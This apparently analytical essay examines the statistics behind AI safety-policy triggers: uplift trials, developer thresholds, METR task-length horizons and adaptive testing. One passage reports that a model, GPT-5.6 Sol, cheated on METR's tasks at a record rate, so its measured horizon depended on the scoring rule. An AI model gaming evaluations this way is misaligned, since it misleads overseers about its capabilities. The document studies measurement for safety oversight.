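The same reasoning applies to comparisons between models. Anthropic also tested Opus 4.6 in a trial where 20 molecular biology PhDs wrote reports with or without the model. The group with the model scored about twice as high, and Anthropic reported no statistically significant difference from Opus 4.5. With about ten people per group, a difference between two models would have to be around 1.3 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two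 models are equally capable.

Equivalence tests need very large samples near the threshold, as the 8,800 in the table shows. A developer can use a smaller sample by acting at a lower measured ratio, with a margin like the one derived for release rules. With ten people per group and the values of σ and μ used above, a developer who wants a 95% chance of catching a true ratio of 2 has to act on any measured ratio above 1.62. With 100 per group, the cutoff is 1.87. Under the ten-person rule, the developer would have had to act on both Opus 4, at 1.82, and Opus 4.5, at 1.97.

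### How the companies word their triggers

All of these calculations need a number, and the main developers' policies rarely include one for misuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A higher threshold, for novel weapons, applies to models that can substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. The policy does include a number for AI research, where one condition is that the pace of progress doubles. This is version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2.

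Anthropic writes in the policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Under the earlier version that applied to Opus 4.6, reaching the 2× line in one evaluation was evidence for a decision but did not automatically mean that the model had reached the capability threshold.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open unprecedented new ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the wording for cyber risk from the second version of the policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". One way for a model to be Critical is to find and develop working exploits for previously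 unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework defines its cyber threshold as "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's wording concerns what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's concerns the harm that follows, so a model could meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. Anthropic dropped the cyber threshold it had left undecided in February 2026. These comparisons date from July 2026, and OpenAI or Google DeepMind may have changed their wording since.

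"Significantly" and "sufficient" can be read in many ways. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Defining "significant" as 2× instead of 1.5× would change more verdicts than any plausible increase in sample size. Choosing between the two requires knowing how scores relate to harm, which an uplift trial does not show.

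### Acting without proof that a model has crossed the line

Claude Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8× that Anthropic considered acceptable, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the danger. It released the model in 2025 with its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections, calling this a "precautionary and provisional action". Ho and Berg (2025) quote that statement in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* and question whether such evaluations can support conclusions about real bioweapons risk. Anthropic's caution was a reasonable reading of the trial, since an interval from 1.8 to 4.1 extends well above 2.8. More recently, Anthropic has treated Claude Opus 5 as having the capabilities covered by its threshold for non-novel weapons, but not those covered by its threshold for novel ones.

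Opus 4.6 was a similar case for AI research. Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to its tools. Five initially said that this was likely or already possible. Anthropic contacted all five, found that they had misread the question or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported a final count of 0 out of 16. Anthropic describes no similar follow-up with the other eleven, and checking only the positive answers could only lower the count. If the respondents were a random sample, even 0 out of 16 is compatible with a true share of up to 17%. Anthropic described the model as being in a "gray zone" and decided to publish a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which its policy required for models past the threshold.

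OpenAI took a similar step in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in November Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

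"We cannot rule it out" works like an equivalence test without a stated limit or error rate. It produces false alarms, and their rate depends heavily on sample size. Suppose a model's true ratio is 1.5, the threshold is 2×, and the developer adds safeguards unless the trial shows at the 5% level that the ratio is below the threshold. With the same σ and μ as before, ten people per group would lead to unnecessary safeguards about 45% of the time, and forty per group about 2% of the time. This rule gives a developer who wants to avoid unnecessary safeguards a reason to run a larger trial.

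## The task length a model completes half the time

An uplift trial compares an average with a fixed number. METR's time horizon is a different kind of measurement, because it is itself a location on a scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent would complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. If p(t) is the share of tasks of human length t that a model completes, the 50% horizon t₅₀ is the length at which p(t) falls through one half. (It is not how long the model can work alone, since models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people.)

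Finding t₅₀ resembles finding the cut-off between two groups. How fast the error shrinks depends on what the tester assumes about p, even when the test results are the same.

### The suite, the curve and the intervals

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from about a second to just under 30 hours. For most tasks, METR timed skilled professionals and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead. Measured times are rarest for long tasks, and only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have them.

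METR runs each model several times on every task, usually six or eight, and fits a logistic curve:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β (log₂ t₅₀ − log₂ t)

The slope β controls how quickly success falls with each doubling of task length. METR fits t₅₀ and β by maximum likelihood, separately for each model. It computes the confidence interval with a bootstrap that resamples task families, then tasks within families, then runs, and refits the curve each time.

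In January 2026, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at 121 minutes (95% interval 74 to 201) and that of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes (170 to 729). Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, after it corrected a fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a fifth. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, The Decoder reported. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, wrote in a 2026 METR note on its limitations that he did not know whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

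METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. The full title includes the phrase "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. The calculations below use the 228-task suite.

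### A logistic horizon is a count of successes

A logistic curve fitted by maximum likelihood always predicts exactly as many successes as the model achieved (apart from METR's weights, discussed below). Suppose that n tasks are spread evenly over 17 doublings of length, from one second to 36 hours, which is roughly how METR's suite looks, and that the horizon is not close to either end. The area under the fitted curve then equals the distance from the shortest task to the 50% point, so

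doublings from one second to t₅₀ ≈ (17/n) × number of successes.

With 228 tasks, each run once, every additional success raises the horizon by 0.075 doublings, or about 5%, whether the task takes ten seconds or ten hours.

The estimate is therefore an ordinary average, and its error shrinks as n^(-1/2). Each task contributes a variance of p(1 − p) to the count, and summing these along the curve gives a standard error of √(17/(nβ)) doublings. METR's fits with a common slope imply a β of about 0.6, so the success rate falls by 15 percentage points per doubling of task length near the 50% point. With 228 independent tasks, the standard error is 0.35 doublings, and the 95% interval extends by a factor of 1.6 in each direction. If only the 79 task families are independent, the factor is 2.3.

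METR's own intervals mostly fall in this range. The interval for o3 extends by a factor of about 1.65 above and below the estimate. GPT-5's estimate is 214 minutes, and its interval runs from 117 to 480 minutes, a factor of 1.8 below the estimate and 2.2 above.

### Assuming only that longer tasks are harder

A weaker assumption than the logistic formula is that p falls steadily with task length and has a nonzero slope where it crosses one half. Monotone (or isotonic) regression fits such a curve. It sorts the tasks by length, and wherever a group of longer tasks has a higher success rate than the group before it, it merges the two and assigns both their average. It repeats this until no such pair remains. The fitted curve is a descending staircase, and the horizon is the length at which it drops below 50%.

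With one run per task, the task length a model completes half the time is the cut-off that separates successes from failures with the fewest errors, just as the earlier cut-off separated harmless from dangerous cases. The error in estimating it therefore shrinks as n^(-1/3). No method can improve on that rate for all monotone success curves, because the lower bound for cut-offs used two curves that were both monotone.

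The constants also carry over, so if b is the slope at the crossing and g is the number of tasks per doubling, the error is (b²g)^(-1/3) times a variable with Chernoff's distribution. With b = 0.15 and 228 tasks, the average error is 0.62 doublings, compared with 0.28 for the logistic fit when the curve is logistic. No method can guarantee an average error below about 0.22 doublings.

Different degrees of smoothness give a series of rates between these two. Suppose p has s derivatives, the last bounded by a fixed constant. The two-point bound compares one success curve with the same curve plus a bump of height h^s and width h at the crossing, for some small h.

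- **The bump is allowed.** Its s-th derivative is of the order of its height divided by its width to the power s, which is h^s/h^s = 1, so a small enough multiple of the bump respects the limit.
- **The horizon moves by order h^s.** Near the crossing the curve has slope b, so raising it by h^s shifts the 50% point by about h^s/b.
- **The squared Hellinger distance is of order h^(2s+1).** The squared change in the success rate is h^(2s), and it affects only a share of the tasks proportional to h.

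The two worlds are hard to distinguish as long as n h^(2s+1) is of order 1, so h can be as large as n^(-1/(2s+1)). The error in the horizon is then of order

h^s = n^(-s/(2s+1)).

This rate is n^(-1/3) at s = 1 and n^(-2/5) at s = 2. The rates are the same for a kink in a curve of unknown shape, because there too the second curve had to rejoin the first without bending too sharply.

A moving average reaches the rate for s = 2. It averages success over a window of task lengths and finds where that average crosses 50%. A window of width h has noise of order 1/√(nh) and, because the curve bends, a bias of order h². The two balance when h is of order n^(-1/5). The table's limit on curvature is the sharpest bend anywhere on a logistic curve with β = 0.6, and the middle row assumes the worst curve within that limit. The best window for 228 tasks is then 4.7 doublings wide. For a horizon of 8 hours,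 it runs from about 1.6 hours to 41 hours, so it extends past the end of the suite.

| What is known about the curve | Rate | 79 tasks | 228 tasks | 2,280 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is logistic | n^(-1/2) | 1.39 | 1.22 | 1.06 |
| Its curvature has a known limit | n^(-2/5) | 1.49 | 1.30 | 1.11 |
| It falls, with nonzero slope at 50% | n^(-1/3) | 1.84 | 1.53 | 1.22 |

Each entry is the average error in the large-sample approximation, given as the factor by which the estimate is too long or too short. With 228 tasks, a model whose true horizon is 8 hours would typically be estimated at about 6.6 or 9.7 hours under the logistic curve, and about 5.2 or 12.3 hours under the monotone one. Halving the error, measured in doublings, would take about 910 tasks under the logistic curve and 1,820 under the monotone one.

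Almost all of the monotone estimate's information comes from tasks near the crossing, and METR's original suite of 170 tasks had few of them. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), shash42 counted 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the horizons of the best 2025 models. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a co-author of the METR paper called time horizon "not very data-efficient" and said the team had made as few tasks as it could.

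If a rule's trigger is already fixed at, say, 8 hours, a tester only has to find out whether the model's horizon exceeds 8 hours. It does exactly when the model completes more than half of 8-hour tasks, so the tester could write tasks of that length and measure the pass rate. The error shrinks as n^(-1/2), with no assumption about the rest of the curve.

### When the curve is not logistic

The logistic fit converges faster, but if its formula is wrong, it can converge to the wrong length. The fit matches the total number of successes, so it estimates the mean of the lengths at which success drops off, whereas the 50% horizon is their median. The mean and median are equal if the curve is symmetric, and otherwise only by coincidence.

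A logistic fit can estimate that a model completes half of 30-minute tasks when it actually completes half of one-hour tasks. Suppose the model completes every task shorter than about one minute. On a logarithmic scale of length, its success rate falls in a straight line to 50% at one hour, then more steeply to zero at four hours. The fall from 100% to 50% is spread over six doublings of length, so it is centered three doublings below one hour. The fall from 50% to zero is spread over two doublings, so it is centered one doubling above. The average of the two centers is one doubling below one hour, so the fit settles on 30 minutes. More data narrows the interval around 30 minutes.

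For models whose horizon is near the length of the suite's longest tasks, the error can have the opposite sign. Alexander Barry, in a note on modelling assumptions for METR (2026), changed the results for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. When the suite has few tasks beyond the model's horizon, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

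Suppose the wrong shape biases the logistic estimate by the same amount, 0.42 doublings. With 228 tasks, the root mean squared error is 0.54 doublings for the logistic fit and 0.77 for the monotone one. The monotone estimate becomes better only at about 1,200 tasks, five times the size of the suite. The moving average would have an error of 0.47 doublings, slightly better than the logistic fit, if its limit on curvature held and there were enough tasks on both sides of the horizon, but there were not enough for Opus 4.6.

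Barry's METR note also tested the logistic shape against alternatives, including monotone regression, a monotone spline and local linear regression. Reasonable choices changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5, and most lowered it. Barry then left out one task family at a time and checked how well each curve predicted it. A logistic curve with one common slope for all models did best, and local linear regression did about as well as METR's standard fit. With only 228 tasks, predictive accuracy alone can't settle which shape is right, even where the choice changes the horizon by hours.

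Nguyen and Fithian got better results by pooling the models. They kept a common slope but replaced log task length with a flexible increasing function that converts human time into difficulty in the same way for all 26 AIs. On held-out families, this fit had better average scores than the common-slope logistic on all 12 of their measures. The improvement came largely from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the two fitted curves nearly coincide.

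The function is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AIs. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flatness also makes the crossing harder to find. If the slope at the crossing is a quarter of its usual size, the error of the monotone estimate is 2.5 times as large. Some of the horizons that Nguyen and Fithian estimate for AIs in this range lie outside METR's 95% intervals.

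Their model also gives each AI an ability score, which isn't a task length. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. This is less surprising if a logistic horizon largely reflects the number of successes, since an ability score in this kind of model depends on much the same count. METR's number may be a good measure of general ability on the suite even where it is a poor estimate of the 50% crossing, but a trigger worded as a task length relies on that estimate.

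### The 80% horizon

METR also reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. On a logistic curve with slope β, this 80% horizon is (ln 4)/β doublings below the 50% horizon. With β = 0.6 that is 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth as long. Opus 4.6 has a shallower fitted curve, and its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, compared with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

If the logistic curve is right, the 80% horizon is only about a quarter less precise than the 50% horizon. But it is more sensitive to the curve's shape, because it depends on β as well as t₅₀. The same change that lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 to 9 hours almost doubled its 80% horizon, to more than 2 hours. Kwa points out in a METR note that doing better on hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon, because two parameters cannot fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. He would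 prefer a monotone spline, but thinks the suite has too few tasks for more than a couple of extra parameters.

Measuring the horizon at higher reliabilities is not currently feasible. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored.

### Runs, families and human times

Six runs on each of 228 tasks give nearly 1,400 results, but n is much closer to the number of tasks because runs on the same task tend to agree. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of all sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

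The GPT-5 figures imply a correlation of roughly two thirds between runs on the same task. By the rule of thumb used for uplift trials, six runs carry as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Even unlimited reruns of every task would reduce the error of the logistic fit by only about another 4%.

Task families reduce n further, because a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others. Each family contains between 1 and 20 similar tasks. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four families of one task each. This is a compromise between counting tasks and counting families. Nguyen and Fithian use the 79 families as their unit when they compare fits, which is safer for predicting how a model would do on new kinds of tasks. If a regulator wrote these exact 228 tasks into a rule, only the runs would be random,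 and repeating them would help. But the result would describe the suite, not the wider set of tasks it represents.

The human times are another source of error. Barry estimates in a METR note that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are probably too long on average, since the highest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates. A rough correction lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7.6 hours, although Barry stresses how uncertain this is.

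Without the logistic formula, such noise could be much more damaging. It blurs the success curve, and undoing a bell-shaped blur is the problem for which Boysen and Munk cited worst-case rates as slow as a power of 1/log n. A trigger can avoid this by referring to METR's recorded times instead of the true ones, but it then inherits whatever is wrong with the recorded times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that random error in the human times widens the horizons' intervals by only 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and taking failed human attempts into account raises them by 28% to 47%. (The doubling time of horizons barely changes.)

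Scoring can matter more than any of this. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Tabbit (2026) lists a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours for the lower figure. A third treatment of the same runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. The horizons under the first two scoring rules differ by a factor of at least 24, whereas the monotone estimate, the least precise in the table, is off by an average factor of 1.5 with 228 tasks.

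## Choosing each test after seeing the last result

METR gives every model the same tasks, and most of them are far too easy or too hard to help locate the 50% point. Fixing the tests in advance like this, or drawing them at random, is called passive sampling. In adaptive sampling, also known as active learning, the tester chooses each test based on earlier results. The n^(-1/3) limit applies only to passive sampling.

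Adaptive testing is faster because it can concentrate tests where the two worlds behind that limit differ. Their curves differ by order Δ, over a window whose width is also of order Δ. Each result from inside the window carries information of order Δ² about which world is real. A passive tester gets only about nΔ results there, for a total of order nΔ³. An adaptive tester can put all n tests in the window, for a total of order nΔ². Setting each total to 1 and solving for Δ gives n^(-1/3) for the passive tester and n^(-1/2) for the adaptive one.

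The Hellinger formula in the two-point method assumed independent observations, so it can't be used to prove that adaptive testers can do no better than n^(-1/2). Castro and Nowak, in *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, use relative entropy instead. The tester's rule for choosing the next test is the same in both worlds, so it cancels out of the log-ratio of their probabilities. The relative entropy between the two worlds is therefore at most n times that of one result at the most informative point. For the earlier example of dangerous and harmless scores, with slope b = 0.8, this gives a lower bound on the average error of about 1/(8b√n). At n = 1,000, no adaptive method can guarantee an average error below 0.5 points on a 0–100 scale, compared with 1.7 points for passive methods.

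### Rates for steep and flat crossings

The gain from adaptive sampling depends on how sharply the probability η passes through one half. Castro and Nowak assume that near the crossing θ

|η(x) − ½| is of order |x − θ|^(κ−1).

As in the payoff problem, κ is 2 for an ordinary crossing and 1 for a jump. Castro and Nowak's *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* derives bounds on the excess error rate of n^(-κ/(2κ−1)) for passive sampling and n^(-κ/(2κ−2)) for adaptive sampling. Their method attains the adaptive bound up to a logarithmic factor. The corresponding location errors are n^(-1/(2κ−1)) and n^(-1/(2κ−2)).

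| Crossing | κ | Passive location error | Adaptive location error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 1 | n^(-1) | exponentially small |
| Ordinary | 2 | n^(-1/3) | n^(-1/2) |
| Flat, like a cubic | 4 | n^(-1/7) | n^(-1/6) |

Adaptive sampling improves the excess error rate from n^(-2/3) to n^(-1) at an ordinary crossing. It hardly helps when the crossing is very flat, because results nearby are close to 50/50. *Information-Based Complexity, Feedback and Dynamics in Convex Programming* (Raginsky and Rakhlin, 2010) describes a similar "law of diminishing returns" in optimisation, where the signal weakens relative to the noise as the search approaches the answer.

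### A staircase on a scale of task length

In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro proposed a simple adaptive method that suits the time horizon. After a success the tester moves to a longer task, and after a failure to a shorter one, in steps that shrink as the test goes on. If x_k is the length of the k-th task in doublings, and Y_k is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the rule is

x_(k+1) = x_k + (1/(bk)) (Y_k − ½),

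where b is the slope of the success curve at the crossing. With b = 0.15 per doubling, as before, the first step is 3.33 doublings, the second half of that, and the third a third. Here is a possible run for a model whose true horizon is 8 hours.

| Test | Task length | Result | Step in doublings | Next length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | success | +3.33 | 10.1 hours |
| 2 | 10.1 hours | failure | −1.67 | 3.2 hours |
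| 3 | 3.2 hours | success | +1.11 | 6.9 hours |
| 4 | 6.9 hours | success | +0.83 | 12.2 hours |
| 5 | 12.2 hours | failure | −0.67 | 7.7 hours |

The estimate is this close to 8 hours partly by luck, since the average error after five tests is roughly a factor of 2.3. In large samples the average error is 0.40/(b√n) doublings. The next table compares the number of tests this method needs with the number needed when the tester spreads tasks at random over the 17 doublings of METR's suite.

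| Average error | Random tasks, curve only known to fall | Random tasks, curve known to be logistic | Staircase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 270 | 53 | 21 |
| Factor of 1.25 | 1,600 | 170 | 68 |
| Factor of 1.1 | 20,000 | 950 | 370 |

The staircase beats the logistic fit to randomly chosen tasks without needing the logistic formula. It saves only a constant factor of about 2.5 over that fit, because both errors shrink as n^(-1/2). The large savings are in the first column, where the rates differ.

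The staircase needs a rough value for the slope b. If the true slope is a quarter of the assumed one, as it might be for horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, the steps shrink too early and the error falls only as n^(-1/4), which is slower than the passive rate. Taking larger steps and averaging the lengths tried avoids this in large samples. Castro and Nowak's method has a similar weakness, because its settings depend on κ and on the steepness of the crossing. Locatelli, Carpentier and Kpotufe (2017) remark in *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* that such quantities are never known in practice, but that other methods that don't require κ attain the best rate on a one-dimensional scale.

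Noisy binary search is much faster when the pass rate jumps at the threshold. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 100, and a model passes 80% of tasks below the threshold and 20% of tasks above it. The tester initially treats every threshold as equally likely and tests at the median, 50. If the model passes, the tester multiplies the weight of each threshold above 50 by 1.6 and of each one below by 0.4, then tests at the new median, 69. If the model fails there, the median moves back to 57. For a version of this search on a grid, Castro and Nowak's bound guarantees an average error below 1.6 points after 100 tests and below 0.02 points after 200.

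At an ordinary crossing, a grid point may lie almost exactly on the threshold, where results are pure noise. In their proof, Castro and Nowak therefore run three searches on slightly shifted grids and accept a location on which two agree. They admit this wastes most of the tests. In their simulation of an ordinary crossing, a version that wasted fewer tests had a lower excess error than passive sampling at every sample size.

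### Adaptive testing of language models

Most adaptive tests of language models rely on item response theory, a statistical model that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each test item a difficulty β and a discrimination α, which measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. In its common two-parameter form, the chance of success is

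p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β))),

and the item's information about θ is α²p(1 − p). For a given α this is largest when the model has an even chance of success.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) starts with an item of medium difficulty and re-estimates θ after every answer. It draws each next item at random from the five most informative ones left, and stops when the standard error of θ is small enough, after at least 30 items. The paper reports needing up to 90% fewer items than the full benchmark. Random sampling is a harder baseline to beat, since 100 random items are already 98% fewer than the 5,600 in HellaSwag.

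Agent tasks cost far more to run than multiple-choice questions, and several studies from late 2026 test adaptive selection on them:

- Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, predict scores on two coding benchmarks from at most 20 tasks.
- Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SecProbe*, measure how well coding agents find and repair security flaws.
- She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, use 574 past runs of a data-analysis agent in daily use, on a benchmark of 519 questions.

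| Study | What the error measures | Random selection | Adaptive selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, HellaSwag | ability | 0.240 with 100 items | 0.157 with 41 items |
| Li and colleagues, TruthfulQA | full score, in points | 2.1 with 100 items | 2.3 with 48 items |
| Johnson and Helm, SWE-bench Verified | full score, in points | 4.8 with 20 tasks | 3.4 with 20 tasks |
| Luo and colleagues, agents not used to build the test | ability | 0.15 with 181 tasks | 0.15 with 140 tasks |
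| She and Lin, one ability per run | full score, in points | 2.94 with 100 questions | 2.92 with 100 questions |
| She and Lin, one ability per run | full score, in points | 1.79 with 200 questions | 1.37 with 200 questions |

These savings are useful, but they are not evidence of a faster rate. Item response theory assumes a formula for the success curve, so random selection can already reach n^(-1/2), and adaptive selection improves the constant. Johnson and Helm's gain on SWE-bench Verified is equivalent to using about twice as many random tasks, close to the factor of 2.5 for the staircase. Every row uses the result on the full benchmark or task pool as its reference, so errors in the benchmark itself do not appear.

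Adaptive selection also makes the plain pass rate a worse estimate of the full score, because the tester picks tasks near the model's limit. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the pass rate on 20 adaptively chosen tasks missed the full score by 13.2 points on average, compared with 7.3 for random tasks. When the item response model was used to correct for difficulty, the errors fell to 3.9 points for adaptive tasks and 5.2 for random ones. A trigger written as a raw pass rate therefore needs such a correction before a developer can test adaptively. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) adds that selecting tasks only for the information they provide tends to favor tasks that are too hard and too similar, which makes the full score harder to recover.

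She and Lin cut the error at 100 questions to 1.97 points by modeling each run as having several abilities instead of one. They still deployed fixed subsets of questions spread across the range of difficulty, because these were simpler to operate. A developer who knows roughly where a model's limit lies can get part of the benefit without adjusting the test as results come in. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) does this by keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed.

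### What a dangerous-capability evaluation would need

The tester has to know how hard each task is before giving it to the model. Li and colleagues estimated item difficulties from the answers of more than 3,000 earlier models. Most dangerous-capability tasks have no such record, a limitation that *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) raises for safety-critical evaluations in general. Difficulties estimated from older models can also give less accurate results for newer ones. When Li and colleagues used only models released before May 2024 to set the difficulties in one science benchmark, the error in estimated ability was 0.126 for later models, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random.

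Suitable tasks must also exist near the crossing. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) proves that adaptive sampling beats passive sampling for a very broad family of classification problems, but it assumes an unlimited supply of cases to choose from. METR's suite has about 13 tasks per doubling of length, and fewer among the longest tasks. A staircase would soon use up the tasks near the horizon, and rerunning them adds little information.

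Choosing tasks adaptively from a fixed suite can never locate the threshold more accurately than running every task. So if the tester knows only that success falls as tasks get longer, an estimate from METR's 228 tasks is still off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Adaptive selection would save computing time, but to reach the n^(-1/2) rate, METR would have to write new tasks near each model's horizon.

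Luo and colleagues automate this step. When their pool has no suitable task, a team of AI agents builds a new software project with planted vulnerabilities, aiming for the difficulty where the test is least informative. Starting from 150 tasks, they reached their target for information with 244, while generating tasks at random required 328 tasks. The target difficulty is only a prediction, which they update after each batch. The best agent passed only 28% of the final 353 tasks, so the pool was still fairly hard for every agent tested. Tasks involving dangerous biology would be much harder to generate and check this way.

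Human trials add a problem of time. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues lasted eight weeks, and a staircase of twenty such trials, one after another, would take three years. Testing in a few large rounds is more practical. Suppose the first round spreads half of the participants over all difficulties and locates the crossing to within order n^(-1/3). The second round puts the rest in a window of about that width, which raises the density of observations there by a factor of n^(1/3). In the formula for the fewest-errors method, the error becomes

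(n × n^(1/3))^(-1/3) = n^(-4/9),

apart from logarithmic factors. A third round gives n^(-13/27), already close to n^(-1/2). Most of the improvement in the exponent therefore comes from looking at the results once and starting a second round.

All of this concerns finding one model's limit on a scale of tasks. Learning where to place the trigger is different because each observation is a whole model. An adaptive tester would have to request a model that scores 47, find out whether it is dangerous, and then request one that scores 52. Developers could approximate this by testing partly trained versions of a model or by limiting its tools. But these versions are near-copies of one another and provide far less information than independent models, so the passive limit is the realistic one for placing the trigger.

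### Noise in the difficulty labels

A tester who asks for an eight-hour task may get one that takes five hours or twelve. *An Analysis of Active Learning With Uniform Feature Noise* (Ramdas, Póczos and colleagues, 2018) studies this kind of error. The tester requests difficulty W, but the result comes from a task of difficulty W + U, where U is an error the tester never sees, distributed uniformly between −σ and σ. The paper also assumes that the success curve is antisymmetric within σ of the crossing, which means that at equal distances from the crossing, the curve is as far above one half on one side as it is below one half on the other.

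At an ordinary crossing, the adaptive rate then stays at n^(-1/2), apart from logarithmic factors, whatever the size of σ. More surprisingly, the passive error improves to order 1/√(σn) once σ is larger than n^(-1/3). Ramdas and colleagues explain that a larger σ allows fewer possible curves, because each must be antisymmetric over a wider region. This rules out the lopsided bumps that cause the cube-root limit. At flatter crossings, the noise also helps directly by making the curve straighter and steeper around the threshold.

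Noise in the labels removes the exponential gain at a jump, because it blurs the jump into a ramp of width 2σ. The adaptive error is then of order σ/√n. In the binary-search example, if labels are off by up to 10 points in either direction, a staircase with the right step size would have an average error of about 0.9 points after 200 tests. With exact labels, binary search guaranteed an error of less than 0.02 points.

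Without antisymmetry, noise in the length labels moves the 50% crossing. The lopsided success curve from the discussion of time horizons falls slowly to 50% at one hour and three times as steeply after that. If true lengths vary uniformly by up to two doublings either way around their labels, a model with this curve passes only 42% of tasks labelled one hour. A staircase would settle at about 41 minutes, and further tests would only narrow the estimate around that wrong length. Adaptive sampling makes this bias matter sooner, because the random error falls below the 0.54-doubling shift after a few dozen tests.

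## Triggers based on faster AI progress

Some triggers depend on how fast models are improving, whatever level they have reached. The evaluator plots progress against calendar time, with each new frontier model as one observation, and looks for a kink where the line turns upwards. Developers use such triggers for automated AI research, because a model that speeds up the building of its successors could make every other danger arrive sooner.

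### The thresholds in force

Anthropic's older threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Later that month it rewrote the policy and defined the threshold as a rate of AI progress.

Anterola and colleagues quote the April 2026 wording, which has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect "double the rate of progress" that it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. The current version keeps the factor of two.

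The doubling applies to the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain, then two years' progress in one year would bring an 81-fold gain.

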